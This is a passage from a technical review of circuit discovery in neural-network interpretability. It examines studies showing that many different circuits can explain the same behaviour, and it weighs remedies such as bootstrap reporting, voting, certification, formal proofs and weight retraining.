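The next step is to explain what each neuron computes. Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to interpret every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Each gate had to fit the neuron's activations and follow from the gates assigned to the neurons before it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

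A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.25 as "on", but AND if we set the threshold at 0.75. Both interpretations fit the activations, and the choice between them affects how we must interpret the neurons in the next layer.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". To test an algorithm, they matched its intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They then replaced a step's value with its value from another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. This is stricter than only comparing outputs, because the algorithm also has to predict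 the effect of interventions. Yet both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, with 159 different matches between steps and neurons.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer on various logic gates and found that larger networks had more explanations. They left out networks where they found no explanation.

| Hidden neurons per layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of matches between algorithms and neurons |
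|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The first column of counts is a lower bound because it includes only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, probably because they had less spare capacity. The number fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations, and it had no significant effect on matches with algorithms. Méloux and colleagues conclude that training can reduce the problem but is unlikely to remove it.

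Their largest example is a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It ends in three layers of three neurons and an output, and this last part has 3,209 circuits that work on the activations it receives. Any working circuit for the earlier layers can feed into any of these, so the whole network also has at least 3,209 circuits. But if the circuits all include all of the earlier layers, they share 117,120 connections and differ in at most 21, so any two have a Jaccard index above 0.999. The example shows that a larger network can also have many working circuits, but it doesn't show that those circuits differ much.

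The tasks are also very simple. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so a circuit has few chances to fail. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* adds that these circuits are made of individual neurons, not attention heads and MLP blocks that write to a residual stream. It treats the results as foundational evidence of superposition, not as a description of circuits in language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear at larger scales, but argue that anyone who expects this should show why.

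### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies to their own result. A pragmatic one is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what the model does, even if other explanations would work as well. They cite a dispute over an interpretability method that may activate dormant pathways, which are routes the model doesn't normally use. Part of its defenders' answer was that its explanations still let them predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. That is enough for people with those aims, but a researcher who wants to know which route the model normally takes would still need to rule out the dormant one.

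Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers who want a unique explanation can get one by choosing the simplest. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they see little reason to reject a circuit just because it has one more node than a completely different one.

They place more hope in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a detailed one. In its full form, the theory requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. Another option is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, as researchers in neuroscience and biology do.

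It may also be impossible to find a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but predict the same observations. The comparison is limited, because experiments can often distinguish two circuits but can't distinguish the two formulations. If one circuit relies on a neuron that the other doesn't use, they predict different results when that neuron is ablated in the full model. Checking only whether each circuit matches the model's answers doesn't test those predictions.

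## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two circuits that share few edges may carry out different procedures, or the same procedure along slightly different paths. The Jaccard index doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures only structural difference. Researchers also test for two other kinds of difference.

| Kind of difference | What differs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The edges | Count the shared edges |
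| Functional | What the circuits do | Run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other |
| Representational | The internal values that carry the information | Copy a value from one run into another and check that the output follows it |

Two circuits can encode information differently yet compute the same function. Suppose two IOI circuits each pass a single number to their last step. The first uses +1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", while the second uses the opposite signs and reverses them at the end. Both always give the right answer, so they have the same function. But if we copy the first circuit's value for "Mary" into the second, the second answers "John".

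### Copying rare and common words

Makou and colleagues looked for all three kinds of difference by asking whether models copy rare and common words in the same way. They used the copying task described earlier, in which a sequence of words recurs and the model must produce the word that followed it the first time. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. Each band contained 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of lengths. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh datasets per condition for each of five models, making 75 runs in total.

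| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from different bands overlap only 0.013 to 0.032 less than circuits from the same band, so most of the structural difference appears even between two samples from one band. The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but don't behave that way.

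To find out what the circuits share, they built a strict core from the edges found in all five conditions and a majority core from those found in at least three. The strict core keeps 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. In the four larger models, the majority core closes at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. As in the 20 IOI runs, a strict intersection leaves out edges that most circuits contain.

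However, the majority core seems to vary between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the majority cores of different bands have a Jaccard index of 0.656. Each core probably contains only those edges of its band's circuit that at least two other conditions share.

Makou and colleagues' test of "band-specific" edges probably measures how well whole circuits transfer, as the table above does, and gives little evidence about edges unique to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, adding these edges to the strict core raised accuracy by 0.756 on the edges' own band and by 0.733 on the others. Adding 0.756 to the strict core's accuracy of 0.124 gives 0.880, and the full circuit's accuracy is 0.879. The sums match in the other four models too. The added edges were therefore probably all of the circuit's edges outside the strict core, including those that most bands share.

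Circuits also transferred better from rare words to common words than the reverse, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found on the two more common bands reached 71.7% on rare words. This is probably because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. An appendix to the same paper reports an asymmetry below 9 percentage points in all models above 70M parameters, so its true size is unclear.

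Circuits with similar accuracy can fail on different prompts. In the four larger models, both circuits in a pair were right or both were wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Given average accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96, this would happen on about 79% to 92% of prompts if their errors were unrelated. This is compatible with the near-zero kappa (agreement beyond chance) in Mahale's multiverse study.

### Exchanging internal values

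For the representational test, Makou and colleagues ran the model on one prompt and replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from another prompt. Models above 70M then gave the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Makou and colleagues patched at the layer where the method worked best. In three of the five models, that was the last layer, where the output depends only on the residual stream at the final position. Replacing it there has to produce the other prompt's answer, however the model represents common and rare words. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, two layers remained after the patch, so the test was slightly more likely to fail. Swapping only the values that identify the word to copy, in the middle layers, would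 be more informative.

The exchange also used the full model, so it compared the bands, not the circuits. A separate analysis compared each circuit's residual stream with the full model's using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of internal values have the same geometry. The median was at least 0.93, which suggests that the different circuits preserve much the same internal values.

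The bands did differ in timing. When Makou and colleagues read off the model's best guess after each layer, it settled on the final answer later for rare words, by up to 29% of the model's depth in the larger models. The full model showed the same delay as the circuits, so the search did not create it, but the delay doesn't require a different mechanism.

### Could the tests detect a real difference?

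To test whether different circuits mean different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the prompt and look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers. The researchers therefore knew, before searching for any circuits, that the two rules used different parts of these six models.

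In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, and each worked almost perfectly on the other samples' prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, compared with about 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Their accuracy on the other rule's prompts was 0.577 in a test that compared only the two rules' answers.

The tests can therefore detect a large difference, but they might miss the difference between two copying routes that share many heads, which is closer to what one would expect for rare and common words. Makou and colleagues also acknowledge that ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so the tests could miss a difference in the positions at which the bands use an edge.

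### A second task and other ablation rules

The replication used subject-verb agreement, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Circuits again transferred well, and the majority core recovered 99.6% to 103.8% of a circuit's accuracy on average. But the circuits showed little structural specialisation by word frequency. In Pythia-410M, for example, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly more (Jaccard index 0.69) than circuits from the same band (0.63). Circuits for rarer nouns weren't consistently larger. The replication therefore supports the finding that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable, but not the finding that word frequency changes which edges ACDC selects.

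For their main results, Makou and colleagues filled ablated edges with corrupted values. When they used position-wise means instead on the copying task, the strict core's accuracy fell almost to zero in the three largest models. Full circuits did better, with accuracies between 0.14 and 0.68 across the five models. Whether the strict core can do part of the task by itself therefore depends on the ablation rule as well as on the edges.

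They also used this test to check whether each circuit's small advantage on its own band was real. The advantage was statistically significant with corrupted values but not with means, and they suggest that it comes from the ablation rule. Yet in the three largest models, the estimated advantage was larger with means (0.048 to 0.069) than with corrupted values (0.016 to 0.028), though the estimates with means were less precise. Makou and colleagues likewise warn, about the agreement task, that significance under one rule and not another doesn't show that the rules disagree.

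### Grading edges or whole components

The earlier figure of up to 85 percentage points for source-level grading comes from the strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy is 0.12 when only its own edges stay intact. It rises to about 0.97 when every outgoing edge of its components stays intact, above the full circuit's edge-level accuracy of 0.88.

If a head sends its output to 50 later components and the search selected one of those edges, source-level grading also restores the other 49. Two circuits with the same heads but different edges are then graded as the same circuit. Source-level grading can therefore show that a set of components is enough for a task, but not that the selected edges are enough or whether two sets of edges are interchangeable.

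### Circuits for variants of one task

Rai and colleagues found many more failures of transfer when they changed the form of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two or with letters instead of names. For each variant they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then tested the circuit for variant $i$ on variant $j$ and compared it with $j$'s own circuit:

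$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) ,$$

where $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on the prompts $D$. The transfer failed if this shortfall was larger than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
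| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 pairs come from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 101 of them involve the box task. The totals are therefore better evidence about that task in the two larger models than about tasks in general. Completing a repeated sequence is the task closest to the one in the word-frequency study, and every pair for it transferred both ways, so the two studies agree on similar tasks.

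In one of the large failures, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence for separate mechanisms. They acknowledge that one-way transfer could mean either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two only partly overlap.

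The fixed circuit size could also cause the failure. A harder variant may need more edges from the same mechanism, and the top 5% for an easier variant may not include them. The noise estimate covers changes in the test prompts but not changes in the circuit. If a second search on new prompts from the same variant produced a circuit that also fell short, the failure would reflect an unstable search. The three samples per band in the word-frequency study provide that comparison.

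Edge overlap was a weak predictor of which circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. The Pythia-1.4B circuits for different bands transferred well despite an index of only 0.366.

### One circuit for two tasks

High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and searched for a single circuit. The table gives faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition and the box task.

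| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the box circuit and 2% are in neither. Each circuit consists of its top 5% of edges, so all three are the same size and these shares determine the Jaccard indices. The mixed circuit shares 83% of its edges with the box circuit, a Jaccard index of about 0.71, but its faithfulness on addition is 0.92 and the box circuit's is 0.12. The mixed circuit shares only 43% of its edges with the addition circuit, an index of about 0.27, but both have a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition.

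A few edges can determine whether a circuit does a task, while more than half of its edges can change without affecting the score. This is why edge overlap predicts transfer poorly.

### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first and then finding a circuit for each group. They call the general approach data-driven circuit discovery. Their version of it, DCD-Cluster, has four steps:

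1. It scores every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, it marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. It compresses these lists of marks to 20 numbers per prompt and groups similar prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
4. It runs an ordinary circuit search on each group.

Grouping by edge scores would avoid the averaging problem in the earlier six-edge example because it would separate the two templates before the search averaged anything.

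The method separated different tasks well. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of IOI prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. Circuits found on one task's groups had almost no faithfulness on the other task, while circuits found on random groups worked on both.

The results within a task were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, DCD-Cluster put most prompts from the two variants into different groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random grouping produced a boundary between variants in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the known number of variants because their automatic rule created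 too many, but a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know that number.

### Is a circuit particular to its task?

A circuit can be necessary for a task because every task needs it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this with six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Its circuits are made of units, which are either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or individual neurons inside MLP blocks. For each prompt, it selects the top 10% of units, and a task's circuit contains those selected on at least half of the prompts.

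Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks:

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B ,$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The study uses EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which scores units with a modified form of the gradient.

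| Units | Method | Median consistency | Specificity gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur across prompts. Replacing the units with mean values instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

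In Gemma 2 2B, the lack of specificity partly follows from how the study chose the circuit size. The top 10% is 24 components, and EAP-IG selected 20 to 24 MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so circuits for any two tasks have to share most of them, and ablating nearly every MLP block would damage almost any behaviour.

Smaller units don't guarantee a useful circuit either. Ablating the neurons that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy on IOI unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also ablated recurring features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's activations with a small number of active features. Accuracy on IOI in Gemma 2 2B was again unchanged. The paper suggests that the recurring features represent the prompt template, while the features that identify the name change from prompt to prompt.

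The scoring method changed the component circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average of 0.56. High overlap between two tasks' circuits may partly reflect which components the method tends to select, so it is weak evidence that the tasks share a procedure.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

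| | Word-frequency study | Task-variant study | Consistency study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Which words to copy | Length, wording or subject matter of the prompt | The task |
| Search | ACDC with a threshold | EAP-IG, top 5% of edges | EAP-IG or RelP, top 10% of components or neurons |
| Ablated values | Corrupted | Corrupted | Zero |
| Main test | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Faithfulness of the circuit alone | Accuracy without the circuit |

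The changes to the prompts account for much of the disagreement. Replacing one word with a rarer one leaves the copying rule the same, so it is reasonable to expect the model to use the same mechanism. Asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require the model to find the answer differently, even though a person would call it the same task.

The studies also set different standards for agreement. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, a variant's own circuit has 3.6 and a borrowed circuit has 2.4. Both circuits choose the right answer, so their accuracy is the same. If the empty circuit scores 0, their faithfulness is 0.9 and 0.6. Rai and colleagues would count this 0.3 drop as a failed transfer if it exceeded the noise. Rai and colleagues judge each pair and direction separately, while Makou and colleagues average over bands for their main result. The 20-point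 asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B might well count as one-way transfer under Rai and colleagues' stricter rule.

Removing a circuit and running it alone can also support opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose addition and IOI both need the first MLP block, and each also needs edges that the other doesn't. Removing the addition circuit removes that block and breaks IOI, so the circuit looks general. Running the addition circuit alone on IOI prompts fails because IOI's own edges are missing, so the circuit looks specific to addition. Both results are correct because the two tasks share only part of their mechanism.

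## Ways to measure and reduce the instability

Researchers have proposed several remedies for unstable circuits, and each deals with a different kind of variation.

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | Variation it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap reporting | One dataset and one search | Average overlap, size and error | The sample of prompts, which it measures but doesn't reduce | Every search setting |
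| Voting | Circuits from repeated runs | The edges that most runs select | Prompts, seeds or search order, if the runs vary them | Settings that all runs share |
| Certification | One dataset and any search method | Components marked in, out or undecided | A limited number of changed examples | Search settings and larger changes to the data |
| Formal proof | A small network and a range of values | A circuit that stays close to the model across that range | Inputs or replacement values within the range | Other inputs, and other circuits that also pass |
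| Hypothesis tests | A finished circuit | A pass or fail on each test | None, because the circuit is fixed | What a second search would return |
| Retraining | A model and a task | A modified model with a smaller circuit | Surplus edges | Search settings, and whether the circuit fits the original model |

Less noisy edge scores, such as CEAP's, and grouping prompts before the search can also help.

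### Reporting overlap with size and error

Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing the average Jaccard index and the spread of circuit error under bootstrap resampling. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, but leave the choice of a principled threshold to wider discussion.

Two circuits of equal size reach a Jaccard index of 0.8 when they share about 89% of their edges. This threshold is strict for tiny circuits, because replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75. A 200-edge circuit can replace 22 edges and still pass. Random circuits also pass once they contain about 89% of the graph's edges, so a search that prunes very little looks stable.

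A search that ignored the prompts and always returned the same edges would get a perfect overlap of 1, so overlap has to be read alongside both circuit error and size.

| Overlap | Circuit error | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The search repeatedly finds much the same working circuit |
| High | High | The search repeatedly finds edges that don't do the task |
| Low | Low | Several circuits work, or a stable core has a changing remainder |
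| Low | High | The search has not found a working circuit, so overlap reveals little about the mechanism |

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index gives every edge equal weight. Suppose two circuits share 10 edges with effects of 9 each, and each circuit also has 100 edges of its own with effects of 0.1 each. The unweighted index is 10/210, or 0.05. Weighting each edge by its effect gives 90/110, or 0.82. Publishing both values would show whether the circuits differ in their high-effect edges or mainly in their low-effect ones.

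### Keeping edges that recur

Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. In the earlier threshold example, a borderline edge entered the circuit in 84% of samples, so it appeared in only one of two runs 27% of the time. A majority vote over five runs would keep the edge 97% of the time, and two such votes would give different results only 6% of the time.

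However, the five runs use five times as many prompts as a single run. One search over all those prompts would do slightly better than voting, and two such searches would disagree 2.5% of the time. Voting is more useful for reducing the variation caused by random seeds and arbitrary search orders, which more prompts don't remove.

Voting can also break a working circuit. Suppose a task needs one shared edge and any one of three routes, and each run finds one route at random. Each route appears in about a third of the runs, so voting leaves only the shared edge, which can't do the task alone. The voted circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test.

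Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the filter mentioned earlier, which drops edges whose scores change sign between resamples. Across 10 samples, 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small had both positive and negative scores. Their filter computes each edge's mean score $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ over $\tau = 10$ bootstrap resamples. It keeps the edge if the interval

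$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies entirely on one side of a chosen threshold.

This interval is too narrow for its purpose. The standard deviation across bootstrap resamples already estimates the uncertainty from a limited set of prompts. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about a third as wide, and more resamples would shrink it further without adding any data. With a threshold of zero, roughly half of the edges whose true average effect is zero would pass.

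The table compares ordinary greedy selection with the filter on the *MIB* validation sets. Higher CPR means better performance, and lower CMD means a closer match to the full model.

| Model and task | CPR, ordinary | CPR, filtered | CMD, ordinary | CMD, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
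| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2 2B, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter improved CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four of them. On the test sets, combining the filter with integer programming improved CPR in four of six cases. These gains in task performance don't show that two samples of prompts would now give more similar circuits.

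### Certifying a circuit against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a guarantee to voting. Their method, first released in February 2026, works with any search algorithm:

1. It deletes each example from the dataset independently with probability $p$.
2. It runs the search on the remaining examples.
3. It repeats these steps 1,000 times and counts how often the circuit includes each component, which can be an edge or a neuron.
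4. It marks a component "in" if the inclusion rate is above a threshold $\tau$ with enough statistical confidence, and "out" if the exclusion rate is. Otherwise it abstains.

Only the components marked "in" form the certified circuit.

The guarantee comes from the deletions. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all the changed examples, and the search sees the same data as before. The edits can therefore lower a component's inclusion rate by at most $1 - p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as

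$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} .$$

For IOI, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which gives a radius of nine edits. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, whatever the new prompts are.

The theorem states that the method's own decision stays the same, but the proof establishes only that a majority of runs would still select the component, not that its inclusion rate would stay above $\tau$. For example, an edge's rate could fall from 0.91 to 0.54 after nine edits, and the method would then abstain and drop the edge.

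Nine edits are also few compared with ordinary sampling variation. The IOI dataset had 100 prompts, and a bootstrap resample of that size leaves out about 37 of them. Other certificates in the paper cover 42 to 59 edits, but they use $p = 0.99$, which leaves one prompt per run on average and would leave none in about 37% of runs. An edge that the search doesn't return for an empty dataset could then appear in at most 63% of runs, too few for certification. The larger certificates therefore depend on how the software handles empty datasets.

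The table gives the highest accuracy of each kind of circuit and the share of components it needed. ResNet-101 is an image classifier, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that such classifiers often misclassify.

| Model and data | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary size | Certified accuracy | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.83 | 70.0% | 0.95 | 33.6% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 0.60 | 40.0% | 0.94 | 34.2% |
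| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.00 | 30.0% | 1.00 | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI with distracting text | 0.99 | 80.0% | 1.00 | 48.7% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 1.00 | 4.0% | 1.00 | 1.0% |

The image results don't show that the circuits explain the classifier. On ImageNet-A, the full model's accuracy is only 0.07, so a circuit with an accuracy of 0.94 behaves very differently from the model. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so one that always answered "crocodile" would have perfect accuracy on the crocodile class. The language results are better evidence of a reduction in edges, although the certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200.

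Certification did better than a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 samples on all five image datasets, so the strict threshold helps beyond averaging. It also takes relatively little computing time when a method scores each example separately, because the program can reuse the scores. On ResNet-101, it took 2.4 times as long as one search. ACDC couldn't save time this way because its decisions depend on earlier deletions.

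A certificate against dataset edits does not guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when the metric changes. In the earlier three-token example, a search limited to one edge keeps edge A under KL divergence and edge B under logit difference. If every prompt has those logits, each edge gets 100% of the votes under its own metric, so both one-edge circuits would be certified even though they share no edges.

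### Proving that a circuit stays close to the model

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit matches its network over a continuous range of values. They use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output for every input in a region. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

The proof can cover a range of inputs or a range of replacement values. An input guarantee covers every input within a small distance of the chosen examples, with the replacement values held fixed. A patching guarantee fixes the examples and covers every replacement value that the ablated components could produce on a region of inputs. Patching guarantees address part of the sensitivity to the ablation rule, but they do not cover zero ablation if the components never output zero on those inputs.

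The method can also guarantee minimality in any of the three senses from the earlier XOR example: removing any single component makes the circuit fail (local minimality), removing any group of components makes it fail (subset minimality), or no circuit with fewer components passes (cardinal minimality). A weaker guarantee, quasi-minimality, requires only that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal makes it fail.

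Stronger guarantees of minimality require more checks. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, while local minimality can require a number that grows with the square of that size. To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components chosen so that every passing circuit must include at least one component from each group. These sets give a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit.

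The experiments used small image classifiers, with neurons or convolutional filters as the components. The table compares circuits found by ordinary sampling with circuits that have an input guarantee. "Robust" is the share of circuits that stayed within the allowed error over the whole region.

| Images | Sampling: time | Sampling: components | Sampling: robust | Proof: time | Proof: components |
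|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

Circuits with proofs are robust by construction and only slightly larger. Each circuit takes about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, or 90 minutes for a patching guarantee. Current verifiers can't handle large language models. Even if they could, a small region around the embedding of "Mary" might contain no other name, in which case the proof wouldn't cover replacing "Mary" with "Alice". A proof of faithfulness also doesn't rule out a second circuit with the same guarantee.

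### Testing published circuits

An earlier approach was to test finished circuits statistically. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
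- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

Two circuits that a compiler had built into small transformers passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the induction circuit (which completes repeated sequences) passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed every test. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges or 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's edges did not change faithfulness much.

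Failing the equivalence test isn't always serious. If the model's logit difference is 4.0 on every prompt, a circuit that always scores 3.9 fails because the model always wins, while a circuit that alternates between 0 and 8 passes because it wins half the time. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant difference, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

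The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is a weak test, because a random 90% of edges includes all of 11 given edges only about 31% of the time. Comparing a circuit with one found by a second search would be a harder test and would also measure stability.

### Training the model to use fewer edges

The remedies so far leave the model unchanged. Circuit Condensation, the August 2026 method by Senthil Kumar, instead trains a behaviour into fewer edges. Each round has four steps:

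1. It ranks the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. It removes the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. It trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's output distribution through the remaining edges.
4. It accepts the cut if task accuracy stays within 0.05 of the full model's and perplexity, a measure of error on ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it restores the previous state and tries a cut half as large, down to 5%.

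On four tasks in eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights.

A program can test every subset of a small circuit's edges. A 13-edge circuit, for example, has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar tested 19 circuits this way and found that 11 contained no smaller working circuit. However, a different circuit elsewhere in the model could still work, and Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the method's three random seeds don't rule this out.

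Some evidence suggests that the condensed circuit still explains the original model. In the median case, an ordinary EAP-IG circuit from the original model contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of a random set of edges of the same size. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 17 of the 24 heads in the condensed circuit have a role in the explanation by Wang and colleagues. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts.

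The agreement in outputs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training directly rewards it. Senthil Kumar also changed the signal that marks which name GPT-2 small should avoid, and checked whether the answer changed as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of cases for the condensed circuit but only 64.5% for the unmodified model. Condensation seems to have made the model fit the explanation better than it did before.

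The condensed circuit therefore explains the modified model and is a hypothesis about the original. A researcher could test this hypothesis by running only the selected edges with the original weights, then ablating those edges in the full original model. The first test may well fail, because searches without training usually needed several times as many edges.

### A reporting plan for one IOI circuit

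A researcher who wants to publish an IOI circuit could combine the affordable remedies as follows. The numbers are suggestions for GPT-2 small.

| Setting | Main run | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 32,491 edges, kept or removed at all token positions | None |
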